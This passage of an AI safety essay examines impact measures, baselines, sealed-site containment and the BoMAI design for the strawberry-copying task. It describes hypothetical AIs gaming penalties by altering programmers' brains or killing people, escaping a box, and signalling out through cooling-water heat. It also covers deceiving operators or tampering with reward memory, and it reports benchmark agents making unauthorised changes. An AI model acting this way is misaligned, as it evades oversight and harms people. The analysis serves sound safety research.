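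Any plan that disturbs the air therefore has roughly the same enormous impact, whether or not it also kills everyone. Because the penalty is about the same for every plan, it has almost no effect on which one the AI picks, if it acts at all. Yudkowsky adds that testing could miss this problem. An early AI with a crude model of the world might believe that most of its actions leave most things untouched, so the penalty would seem to work until the AI learned more physics.

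A more capable AI might find ways to lower the penalty. It could build machines that steer the weather back to the course it would have taken, or spread across galaxies to hold matter near its expected positions. It could alter its programmers' brains so that they behaved as they would have if it had done nothing. An AI that cured cancer could keep annual deaths at their previous level by killing people in other ways. Each of these plans might lower *R*, so a measure meant to limit the AI's influence would give it reasons to control everything.

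### Comparing forecasts instead of outcomes

One remedy is to compare what the AI expects with and without its action. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this in an early post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. The result depends on whether the formula averages before or after taking the difference. Suppose the chance of a hurricane hitting Florida next year is 30 percent whether or not the AI acts, but any action changes the weather enough to make the outcomes with and without it independent. The chance that a hurricane hits in only one of the two possible worlds is then 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent. A formula that takes the difference before averaging gives every action this large penalty, while one that averages first compares the two probabilities and gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

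Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and in the comments on the post he imagined an AI that only answers questions. Someone reads its answer and sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane. Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that the AI has no reason to believe one pattern of electrons in its circuits makes a hurricane less likely than another.

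That answers the Florida case as long as the AI cannot trace the effects of a sneeze. If it learned to start a hurricane with a well-chosen movement, the two probabilities would differ and the penalty would apply, as it should. Yudkowsky also worries that ignoring unforeseeable effects might permit an AI to release a poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. That depends on which forecasts the formula compares. A poison that kills one unknown resident in a city of a million raises each person's risk of death by only one in a million but raises the expected number of deaths by one.

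Side effects could be measured in physical terms by forecasting the positions of large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets, but under this measure killing every human can be a trivial impact. In Armstrong's counterexample, which Naiff and Goel quote, an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and estimates that in a billion years this will noticeably change the planets' orbits. Killing everyone would displace far less mass. Measured as mass times distance, even shifting the Earth by a thousandth of a millimetre is about equal to carrying every human body through the planet. Better forecasting doesn't help, because the AI already expects the change in orbits. The formula leaves out the fact that people care much more about their lives than about small changes in orbits.

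### Millions of well-chosen variables

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore have people choose what to measure, but try to make the choice matter less by including a great many variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong's earlier post suggests the quantity of pesticides used for growing strawberries. They want millions or even billions of such variables. The AI doesn't have to measure them, only to estimate how they would differ. People don't have to care about Io, because the list is meant to catch an AI before it has taken over enough of the world to set every variable to its expected value.

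The baseline is a world in which the AI never started. To make that world well defined, the signal that turns the AI on passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* mean that the signal gets through and *¬X* that it does not, and let *V_w* be the complete set of values that the variables have in a possible world *w*. One of the measures is

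*R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|*

Taken literally, this formula understates side effects. Suppose there are ten independent yes-or-no variables, each as uncertain as a coin toss if the AI stays off. Each of the 1,024 combinations then has a probability of 1/1,024. An AI that forces one variable to "yes" doubles the probability of half the combinations and makes the rest impossible, so each probability changes by only 1/1,024. With a billion variables, *R* would be negligible unless the AI fixed nearly all of them. Comparing each variable separately gives a more sensible result, a change of 0.5 for the forced variable. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula could work.

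They also describe a measure that needs no list of variables and is based on how hard it is to detect that the AI was ever turned on. If no trace remains of a supposed inhabitant of nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, an ideal observer could be given a random share of all the facts about the world 50 years from now and asked whether the AI had been turned on. The smaller the share the observer needs before one answer fits the facts ten times better than the other, the larger the AI's impact. This is closer to a purely physical criterion, but an observer with unlimited powers might detect even a very careful AI from a tiny share of the facts.

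The strawberry task is awkward for both measures because success would attract attention. People would write about two strawberries that matched cell for cell, copy the methods and fund new laboratories. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the mere news that an AI has done something may change later research and policy. There may then be no safe value of *μ*, because any value low enough for the AI to act would also let it have a large impact. They advise against turning *μ* down until something happens, since a million harmless steps could be followed by one that leads to disaster.

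They get around this by exempting the intended result. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, the stock is chosen at random. The formula then compares only worlds in which the chosen stock does best. Without the AI, that happens by luck once in a thousand times, so the AI can imitate an ordinary world in which the random choice was lucky. But Yudkowsky chose matching strawberries because no existing technology can produce them. A world in which they appeared without the AI would be so strange that resembling it offers little reassurance.

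### Counting lost options

Two later measures compare what can still happen, rather than what does happen. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2018, penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach. The reachability of state *s* from state *x* is *γ* raised to the number of steps needed, where *γ* is a number slightly below 1. A state that takes no steps has reachability 1, and an unreachable state has 0. The penalty is the average loss compared with a baseline state *b*:

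*R = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(reach(b; s) − reach(x; s), 0)*

Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner proposed in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, begins with the idea that a bad impact reduces our ability to achieve our goals. Turner removes the word "bad" and measures changes in the AI's own ability to achieve a range of goals. In the version that he and two colleagues published in 2020, *Qᵢ(s, a)* is how well the AI could achieve auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now, and ∅ again means doing nothing:

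*R = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

A small example is enough to compare the measures. A robot has to cross a room from left to right. The direct route takes one step but breaks a vase beyond repair, while a detour that avoids the vase takes two. If we ignore the middle of the detour, there are four states. With *γ* = 0.9, their reachability is as follows.

| State to reach | If the robot stays | After the detour | After the direct route |
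|---|---|---|---|
| robot left, vase whole | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| robot right, vase whole | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| robot left, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| robot right, vase broken | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1 |

The detour loses 0.19 in the first row and 0.09 in the last, an average of 0.07. The direct route loses 1 and 0.81 in the first two rows, an average of 0.45. If the reward for crossing also shrinks with time, it is 0.81 after the detour and 0.90 after the direct route. The robot then takes the detour for any *μ* between about 0.24 and 11.6. If *μ* is lower, the robot breaks the vase, and if *μ* is higher, it stays where it is.

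For attainable utility, suppose the two auxiliary goals are "robot on the left" and "vase whole", and the whole crossing counts as one action. If the robot stays put, each goal has a value of 1. The detour lowers the first value to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.1/2 = 0.05. The direct route also lowers the second value to 0, for a penalty of 1.1/2 = 0.55. But if "robot on the left" is the only auxiliary goal, both routes have a penalty of 0.1, and the robot breaks the vase to save time. Coarse variables have the same weakness. If "the vase is whole" is on the list, the direct route scores 1 and the detour 0, but if the only variable is the temperature of the room, both score 0.

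Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation also counts gains. An AI that disables its off switch or takes over a power station becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so attainable utility preservation penalises these actions. It would also penalise inventing the biotechnology needed for the strawberry task, because that technology would be useful for many other things. *Towards a New Impact Measure* similarly distinguishes improving an algorithm narrowly for the job at hand, which has a low impact, from developing powerful algorithms with wide uses.

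Measures of the AI's own abilities have a loophole that Armstrong described and Naiff and Goel review. An AI forbidden to become more powerful can build a second AI that acts freely, while the first one's abilities hardly change. Persuading a person to do the work would have the same effect. Coarse variables don't have this loophole, since they describe the state of the world regardless of who or what changed it.

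### Which world to compare with

All these formulas need a baseline, and three simple choices give an AI different bad incentives.

| Baseline | Comparison world | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| starting state | the world as it was when the AI began | the AI stops changes that other people make |
| inaction from the start | the world if the AI had never acted | the AI undoes the good it has done |
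| stepwise inaction | the world if the AI did nothing at this step | the AI leaves its own mess behind |

Krakovna illustrated the first failure on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, with the example of a person about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. The sushi is uneaten in the starting state, so an AI that uses that state as its baseline has a reason to push the sushi off the belt, out of the person's reach. In the strawberry task, such an AI might try to stop every other fruit in the laboratory from ripening.

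Comparing with inaction from the start avoids this, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it causes a different problem when the AI's job is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing, so once the AI has collected its reward for the rescue, it can reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt.

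Stepwise inaction includes the rescued vase in its baseline, so the AI leaves it alone. Krakovna at first preferred this baseline, but changed her mind because of a case in which an AI opens the front door to go shopping. At the next step, the door is already open in the comparison world, so the AI would be penalised for closing it, even though wind or burglars may come in. Naiff and Goel cite another problem case, a self-driving car approaching a bend, which will crash if it does nothing.

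An AI that has grown two strawberries should sterilise its equipment and destroy leftover engineered cells, which is like closing the door. It should not destroy the strawberries or erase what people have learned from them, which would be like returning the vase to the belt. Both kinds of action would bring the world closer to how it would have been without the AI. Krakovna suggests that a better task reward could handle the vase, for example if the AI earned reward for every moment the vase stayed whole instead of once for rescuing it. She told AXRP that she did not know how to separate side effects from all the welcome consequences of finishing a task.

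Krakovna and colleagues later tried to derive the penalty from a reason for caring about side effects: people may want to do other things in the same environment afterwards. The AI gets extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only those that a reference agent could also have completed after doing nothing. Tasks involving the sushi don't count, since the sushi would have been gone anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance. With chance, the comparison is less clear. If there is a 10 percent chance that a person will come in to eat the sushi, the AI should leave it for them if they come and not destroy it if they don't, but averaging over the two cases doesn't capture that.

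### From gridworlds to office software

The first experiments used gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and taking the shortest route means pushing it into a corner, where nothing can move it again. Krakovna and colleagues found that an ordinary learning agent took this route. So did an agent penalized for being unable to return to the starting state, because every route in this room made a return impossible and so carried the same penalty. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties pushed the box to a place from which it could still move.

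The sushi and vase worlds produced the incentives described above, but in the first version of the vase world, the agent earned its reward repeatedly by taking the vase off the belt and putting it back on. Krakovna changed the world to prevent this, and later said the real fault was a badly designed reward.

Researchers then tried larger worlds, including SafeLife, a set of puzzles released in 2019 that uses the rules of the game of life, the toy universe in which ARC's gliders move. An agent has to build or remove certain patterns, and the test measures how much it disturbs others. Turner and two colleagues reported in 2020 that preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single, randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in task performance. This was encouraging because nobody had told the agent which patterns mattered. But in a small world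 made of a few types of square, a random goal is likely to depend on most of what is there. That is much less certain in the real world, which contains far more kinds of things.

Tests of today's AI agents measure side effects more directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 jobs involving email, calendars and support tickets, totalling 2,211 runs. Each job came with a list of the changes the user had authorised. A program replayed every change the model made and, apart from minor bookkeeping, counted any change not on the list as collateral damage. For example, a model asked to answer a customer's email about an outage might also add a comment to a linked internal ticket.

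The 11 models achieved the user's goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8 percent included such changes. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though these two models completed similar shares of their tasks. All 11 were older than the best models available when the results appeared. Unauthorised changes were most common when a request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's email when two emails fitted the description. The models had been told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8 percent of them. On the other jobs, the rate of unauthorised changes was 8.4 percent.

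The benchmark does not need an impact measure because office software records each change as a separate operation, so people can list the permitted operations and forbid the rest. No such log exists for physical changes such as breathing out, warming a room or shedding bacteria. A list of permitted physical changes is more practical inside a sealed site. The benchmark records only whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did, and people had to decide for each job what the user had authorised.

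### Can a measure be objective, safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that impact measures can avoid such decisions. In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he argued that it is hard for a measure to be objective, meaning independent of human values, while also preventing every catastrophic plan and letting the AI do useful things. Any two of these are easy to combine. If success is worth at most 1, a penalty of 1.01 for anything except inaction is objective and safe, but the AI never does anything. Dropping the penalty keeps the measure objective and the AI useful, but the AI is unsafe. A measure based on a complete account of human values would be safe and useful but not objective.

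Shah said he believed this but had not proved it. Turner replied that people had been too quick to call such problems impossible before, and that his proposal had taken one person two months. He had wanted the measure to be independent of values because an impact measure is most useful as a backup when attempts to teach an AI human values have failed. A measure that relied on the same teaching might fail at the same time. Krakovna, however, told AXRP that she largely agrees with Shah and thinks a measure that is both useful and independent of values is probably impossible.

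*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) argues for this view with the example of a bucket of water. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and if it takes the fastest route, it will kick the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by refilling the bucket. If they need that exact balance for an industrial process, undoing the damage takes a lot of work. And if the water is from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, nothing can replace it.

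Armstrong argues that always avoiding the bucket wouldn't work, because almost every action destroys something that someone could treasure. An AI that refused all such actions could do almost nothing. An AI therefore has to know when kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required, and he argues that only human preferences distinguish these cases.

Physical facts can still give an AI a reason to protect the salt-balanced water. One commenter supposed that the water was meant for a nuclear reactor that would explode if the balance were wrong. An AI could predict the explosion and avoid the bucket without knowing anyone's wishes. Another argued that a rare and expensive mixture is useful for many possible goals, so measures based on attainable goals should protect it more than ordinary water. Neither argument covers the bath water, because its loss has no notable physical consequence except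 in the mind and behaviour of the person who kept it, and a human-blind AI has no detailed model of that person.

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI must paint every car pink with as little impact as possible. Owners will gasp when they see their cars, and people do not want the AI to prevent this by damaging their eyesight. The impact measure could exempt all consequences of painting the cars pink, but if the paint contained tiny machines that copy themselves, this would also exempt their spread, even if they consumed the owners. People can distinguish these effects by judging one acceptable and the other terrible, but a measure that relies on that distinction depends on the value judgements it was meant to avoid.

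He considered a distinction that doesn't mention values. Nearly every way of painting cars pink causes people to notice, while very few cause the paint to replicate, so the AI could be allowed only the typical consequences of success. But he saw that people would want an AI shutting down a nuclear power station to prevent a release of radiation more reliably than a typical shutdown would. It's also unclear what a typical method of matching strawberries would be, since nobody has ever used one.

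### How much information about preferences is enough

Defenders of impact measures mostly answer that a measure needs some information about human preferences, but much less than a full account. Krakovna suggests including this information in how the measure divides the world into states or how it weights them. In the bucket case, people could give more weight to states in which the bath water is preserved. They could also lower *μ* if the robot has to cross the pool to put out a fire. Krakovna is unsure whether this is easier than teaching an AI human values in general, but thinks a separate penalty would at least make the AI's reward easier to understand.

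Naiff and Goel give several reasons why measuring side effects might be easier than listing what people value. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good still agree that it is a large change. If they disagree about its size, the AI can use the largest estimate anyone gives. Overestimating an impact makes the AI less useful but not less safe. The measure can also track things that people don't value for their own sake, such as the Moon, if losing them would affect things people do value. These reasons are a good argument that the measure needs less information, but they don't show that anyone can collect that information without studying people.

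Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an AI could infer some of what people value from the state of the world. If a room is full of people and a vase in the middle is intact, they have probably been walking round it. An AI that works out which preferences would have led people to leave the room in this state can infer that they don't want the vase broken. This method is of little use to a human-blind AI, because it requires a model of how people act on their preferences.

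Yudkowsky suggests a more modest use for a measure that can't separate good effects from bad ones. The AI could sort a plan's expected effects by size and show the largest to its operators, who would approve some and reject others. This leaves the judgement to people and requires only that the list include every large effect. Arbital's *Safe impact measure* adds that any such measure must not raise so many false alarms that no plan stands out as having a low impact. The operators' answers must also apply only to the particular plan, because an AI that learned to predict them would no longer be human-blind.

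Turner later changed what he wanted from impact measures. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argues that an event must change something physical to feel impactful, but that many physical changes don't feel impactful. The impact depends on whether people become less able to get what they want. He therefore cares less about identifying every side effect than about stopping an AI from taking so much power that people can no longer correct it or pursue their own goals. On this view, the bucket example is a distraction, because an AI that ruins some bath water still leaves people able to give it better instructions. But "do nothing else" is stricter, since it also forbids ruining the bath water.

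Turner's *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes a broader doubt from Paul Christiano. Christiano expects people to use AI to cope with a quickly changing world, and asks in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more "objective impact" than the intended ones. The strawberry task is better suited to an impact measure than the work he has in mind. Its intended result is two strawberries on a plate, and most of the disasters Yudkowsky fears from it, such as extra superintelligences and giant fortresses, would be much larger changes by almost any measure.

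### Where human values enter the formulas

None of the formulas needs a model of people once someone has filled in all its parts. People have to choose those parts first, and some of the choices depend more on human values than others.

| Choice | Where it appears | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| list of variables | coarse variables | coverage: a harm that affects none of them goes unpenalised |
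| division into states, and their weights | relative reachability | coverage: the salts in the bucket may not count |
| auxiliary goals | attainable utility preservation | coverage if people fix the goals or draw them at random, content if they must be what people want |
| size of *μ* | all of them | choice as a number, coverage in whether the number is safe |
| baseline | all of them | choice once defined, coverage in what it leads the AI to prevent or undo |
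| exempt effects | any measure that allows a result | coverage as a fixed list, content as "effects people welcome" |

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they depend on how people divide the world into states. If every arrangement of molecules were a separate state, almost any act would make nearly all of the earlier arrangements practically unreachable, and the measure would fail as the sum over atoms does. If the states are defined only by where the bucket is and how full it is, the AI can replace the bath water with tap water without penalty.

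A gap in an impact measure, unlike one in the criterion for matching cells, can let harm to people unconnected with the strawberries go unmeasured. Designers can make such gaps rarer by adding variables and auxiliary goals, and because nobody needs the strawberries urgently, they can use a measure that is far too strict. But the measure must still permit the research and biotechnology the task requires, and people have to decide which effects of that work to allow.

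## Limiting the work to a sealed site

People could avoid much of that decision by allowing almost any effect in one place and almost none anywhere else. A defender of the strawberry task suggested this in the comments on Soares's essay. The participant who doubted that cellular identity is a scientific concept had also asked where the limits of "nothing else" lie, since even research done entirely in simulation uses electricity and ends with somebody printing DNA. This participant preferred a test named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee, because anyone can easily check whether the robot has affected anything outside the house.

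The defender answered that the coffee test needs a far less capable machine, since a person could do the whole job by watching through a camera and steering the robot. But the strawberry task could also be confined to an enclosed space. People could put plenty of resources into a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and let the AI work there. In physics, a macrostate is the large-scale condition of something, such as its temperature and pressure, as opposed to the positions of its molecules. The AI would have to avoid any large direct effect on the world's macrostate, and avoid deliberately changing it by indirect means.

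Walls help most with direct effects, because a meter in a wall can record what actually passes through, without comparing the world with one that never happened, as an impact measure does. Meters cannot show whether an AI is deliberately steering anything, because that depends on its reasons for acting.

### A sample specification

Suppose that the site is a sealed stadium containing a million cubic metres of air. A specification might read:

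- *Boundary:* the outer surface of the walls, floor and roof, including the only door.
- *Period:* one year from the moment the door closes.
- *Matter:* all materials, and the plate, go in before the door closes. At most one gram of matter leaves during the period.
- *Energy:* one megawatt of electricity enters, and at most one megawatt leaves as heat.
- *Information:* a single signal leaves, at the end, to report that the work is finished.

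If *j* is the mass that passes outwards through one square metre of the boundary in one second, the matter clause adds up *j* over the whole surface *S* and the whole period *T*:

*M = ∫_T ∫_S j dA dt ≤ 1 gram*

People would choose these figures for their own reasons, but a human-blind AI could easily apply all five clauses. It is less certain that the clauses are practical or that they rule out what matters.

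The energy clause has to allow heat to leave the site. If a megawatt of power entered the stadium and no heat left, the air would warm by about 100 degrees on the first day, not counting the heat absorbed by the walls and equipment. But the AI could use the escaping heat to send messages. By making the cooling water slightly warmer or cooler once a minute, it could send 525,600 bits in a year, enough for an essay of about 11,000 words. The specification can close this channel by requiring the site to draw constant power, with an ordinary heater outside the AI's control using whatever the AI does not.

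Gases are a bigger problem for the one-gram limit. The air in the stadium weighs about 1,200 tonnes, and changes in the weather put pressure on any sealed building. When the pressure outside falls by 3 percent, the air inside pushes up on a roof of 20,000 square metres with a force equal to the weight of some 6,000 tonnes. Biosphere 2, the sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived for two years in the 1990s, had large flexible chambers that expanded and contracted to relieve this pressure. It still leaked roughly a tenth of its air each year, which for the stadium would be 120 tonnes. The specification therefore needs a separate, much higher limit for ordinary air, and lower limits for everything that might be mixed with it, because a gram of nerve gas is far more dangerous than a gram of carbon dioxide.

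Operators who receive only a "finished" signal learn almost nothing about whether the strawberries match. A full record of gene activity, at one byte for each of the 36,173 genes in each of 3.3 million cells, would take about 120 gigabytes per fruit. A record that large could easily contain a description of the biotechnology behind the fruit, which other people could use if the record left the site. The operators could instead install their own instruments inside and let out only a verdict of "match" or "no match", but they would then have to trust those instruments completely.

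The strawberries weigh far more than a gram, so the matter clause needs an exemption if they are to leave, and the formula for cellular identity can't show that they contain nothing else of importance. They could stay inside the stadium, since the task doesn't require anyone to eat them. But all the ceilings expire after a year, and whoever then opens the door releases everything the AI has left behind. Either the door has to stay shut, or the specification has to stay in force until people have sterilised or destroyed the contents.

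The walls also have to be built as described. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four hacking exercises in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems. This happened because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. Builders of a stadium could look for similar mistakes by releasing a tracer gas inside and trying to detect it outside. They should also write each ceiling as a limit the AI has to respect, not as a fact about the walls, because an AI that believes nothing can escape has no reason to be careful with a dangerous microbe.

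### A picogram that doubles

One picogram, a trillionth of a gram, is about the mass of a single bacterium. If it escapes and doubles freely, it exceeds a gram after 40 doublings, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. A cell that divides once an hour would get there in less than two days. Another 40 doublings would produce 1.2 million tonnes. (In practice food runs out long before that, but a microbe can do a great deal of harm first.)

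Lowering the ceiling barely helps. If something of mass *m* doubles every *d* hours, it reaches mass *M* after

*d × log₂(M/m)* hours

so a ceiling a thousand times stricter buys only ten more doublings. For inert dust, half the mass usually means about half the effect. For anything that copies itself, the important question is whether even one gets out.

A specification can limit that probability instead of the mass. Good air filters stop at least 99.97 percent of particles of the size that is hardest to catch. If 10,000 engineered cells reach such a filter, about three get through. If filters in a row fail independently, the chance that any of the 10,000 cells gets through is about one in 1,100 with two filters and below one in a million with three. These probabilities are physical quantities, but they are hard to verify for a cell that can travel in ways its makers did not expect.

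A ban on removing anything that copies itself would be simpler, but it would also cover seeds, microbes and, if their achenes held living embryos, the strawberries themselves. Whether an object can copy itself also depends on outside conditions. A virus needs a host cell, and a strawberry seed needs soil, water, light and several months. Growers can also raise whole strawberry plants from scraps of leaf in a dish of nutrients and hormones, so even a piece without seeds can multiply.

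The clause therefore has to name test environments, such as soil, seawater, human skin and nutrient broth, each at several temperatures. An object counts as a replicator if, after some fixed time in any of these environments, the expected number of objects of its kind is greater than one. "Of its kind" needs a tolerance, since descendants mutate. The clause also needs an exemption for the mould spores that are already everywhere outside, and another tolerance so that an engineered spore with one altered gene doesn't qualify for the exemption.

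People are the most awkward thing to include in the test environments. A printed recipe for the new biotechnology does nothing in a dish of broth, but people in a city might make thousands of copies of it, just as gardeners might propagate an unusually sweet strawberry. If the environments include people, whether an object counts as a replicator depends on whether people want more of it, which is dependence of content. Leaving people out lets a machine apply the clause without judging what they want, but the clause would then allow the recipe.

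For waste, the operators could avoid defining copies. Laboratories commonly treat contaminated material with pressurised steam at 121 degrees, and a specification could require this for everything that leaves the site. However, the treatment would cook the strawberries. The evidence that it works also comes from tests on known organisms, and a capable AI might build something hardier. "Nothing that copies itself leaves" can be written in physical terms, but how much it covers depends on which environments or treatments people choose to list.

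### Removing the reason to reach outside

An AI with an incentive to affect the outside world would search for gaps in all these clauses. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that would have no reason to search for them.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0.

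Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.6 for each. After step 40, it could persuade the operator to leave and build a machine that would guarantee it the maximum reward forever. It would then finish the episode with 24 points instead of 60. The machine would come too late to add to that total, and BoMAI gives no weight to later episodes. This argument doesn't depend on keeping BoMAI ignorant of the world outside the room. As *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) points out, a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that such a world exists without ever observing it.

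The weak point is that BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and two theories fit its experience equally well. Its reward might be the number that the operator types, or it might be the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the episode. If BoMAI learned the memory theory, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number.

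To discourage such theories, Cohen and colleagues penalise the memory a theory needs to predict what happens within an episode. A theory that needs *ℓ* memory cells for this starts with a weight proportional to *β^ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. Memory used between episodes is not penalised. If only the room matters in a theory, events outside can be computed after the episode is over, but if outside events affect the current reward, they must be computed during the episode. If this takes 20 extra cells and *β* is one half, the theory starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have.

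The guarantee in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* relies on two main assumptions:

- *Prior support:* the true description of BoMAI's environment is among the theories it considers.
- *Space requirements:* any sufficiently accurate theory in which BoMAI's actions affect its current reward by way of the outside world needs more memory than the true description.

A theory is *benign* if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode bring about. Let *ν(i)* be the theory that BoMAI finds most probable at the start of episode *i*. The theorem is that, as *β* approaches 0,

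*P(for some i₀, ν(i) is benign for every i > i₀) → 1*

Designers can make it as likely as they wish that BoMAI will, from some episode onwards, plan only with benign theories, by choosing a small enough *β*. With experience, the theory BoMAI ranks highest becomes accurate, and if *β* is small, that theory will probably also end up needing no more memory than the true description. By the space assumption, any accurate theory within that memory limit is benign. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions during some of the early episodes.

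The theorem does not specify when *i₀* occurs. For the episodes before it, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that BoMAI should learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. Their evidence for the space assumption is indirect and comes from a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, where, among AI agents that scored above the median, those that worked in larger environments used more memory. The algorithm would also take far too much computation to be practical, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds. The theorem does not apply to the trained networks of 2026, which do not choose between explicit theories with weights like *β^ℓ*.

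The design still suits the strawberry task in that its reward doesn't have to come from a person. Cohen and colleagues mostly assume that a human operator gives the reward, so BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing whether or not it is right. They consider this tolerable because operators can learn from harmless deceptions and try again. But they also allow an automatic source of reward for simple tasks. In the stadium, instruments that compare cells could supply the reward, so the AI would not need anyone inside whom it could try to persuade.

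In other respects, the stadium is much harder to protect than the room. BoMAI can only print text, while an AI that makes strawberries needs robots and a laboratory, and could drill through a wall without touching the button. Any breach would have to end the episode, perhaps by triggering pressure sensors in the walls. The length of the episode also matters, because if something leaked out in the first month of a year-long episode, its effects could come back and help the AI before the year was over.

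The theorem also leaves BoMAI indifferent to the outside world rather than careful with it. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might threaten the operator with a disaster outside to get a higher reward. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. That reply works for text on a screen but would not work for a stadium full of engineered cells, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to give up any reward to keep a dangerous cell contained. The ceilings on what leaves the site are therefore still necessary.

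### Boundaries around people

A different approach puts the boundaries around people instead of around the AI. It comes from David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who later started a British government programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes his *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* of December 2022. ("Deontic" refers to what rules permit or forbid, and an MVP is a minimum viable product, the simplest version that works.)

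The hypothesis is that, given a model of how the world could develop, people can find a set of understandable features of its possible histories, each with a score of 0 or less. Humanity would very probably survive if all the scores stayed close to 0, and technologies within reach of present science could very probably keep them there. A feature might be "no machine breaks anyone's skin", with a score that falls further below 0 for each breach.

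Dalrymple's optimism came largely from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on defining boundaries mathematically. One tool for this is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside. It satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition, meaning that once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. The definition doesn't refer to what anyone wants. A cell's membrane is roughly a Markov blanket, and so are a person's skin and senses.

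Dalrymple thinks a rule about boundaries could plausibly be weaker than the whole of human ethics but still imply "don't kill everyone". *Safety First* quotes him as saying that such rules would cover violence and pandemics, which cross people's boundaries from outside. They would probably not let an AI treat cancer, which develops inside. That would seriously limit an AI meant to help people, but not one that only has to make strawberries.

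A human-blind AI might manage with rules of this kind, because its crude model of people as warm, breakable objects is enough to locate their skins, though not to identify their wishes. But light, air and sound cross those skins all the time, so the rules would need upper limits like those for the stadium. They would also have to restrict only what the AI itself does. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* includes the idea of a "night watchman" that defends everyone's boundaries and can credibly threaten force, but an AI that policed the world in this way would be doing much more than copying a strawberry.

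Critics doubt that rules about boundaries are enough to ensure even humanity's survival. One pointed out that people cross each other's boundaries constantly, and that surgeons do so for good reasons. The same critic imagined an AI that never breaks anyone's skin but runs the entire economy until people have forgotten how to manage without it, and then stops. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* objected that no finite list of rules could ensure humanity's survival, and that following only a rule such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could lead to a dystopia.

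The philosopher William D'Alessandro advised supporters of the approach to read the older debates rather than reinvent them. Philosophers have argued about rules against using or invading other people since at least Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s. Political theorists also distinguish non-interference from non-domination. A servant whose kind master never gives orders suffers no interference but is still dominated, because the master could start giving them at any time. People who depended on the AI running the economy would be in a similar position long before it stopped.

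A commenter on *Safety First* raised a more practical doubt. If transformative AI arrives soon, it will almost certainly contain a language model. People have written a great deal about human values, so such an AI would have plenty of the information that Dalrymple's rules were meant to make unnecessary. This is a reason to question how many designers will need value-free rules, but it doesn't help those who want to keep an AI human-blind.

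Boundaries around people could protect them if something got through the stadium walls. A microbe that escaped and infected someone would break a rule about personal boundaries even if it weighed only a picogram. But a microbe that killed only wheat would not break that rule at first, although the resulting famine could kill millions. To prevent that, people would have to add a boundary around wheat, or require the AI to predict what happens to warm, breakable objects when they have nothing to eat.

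## What "then stop" requires

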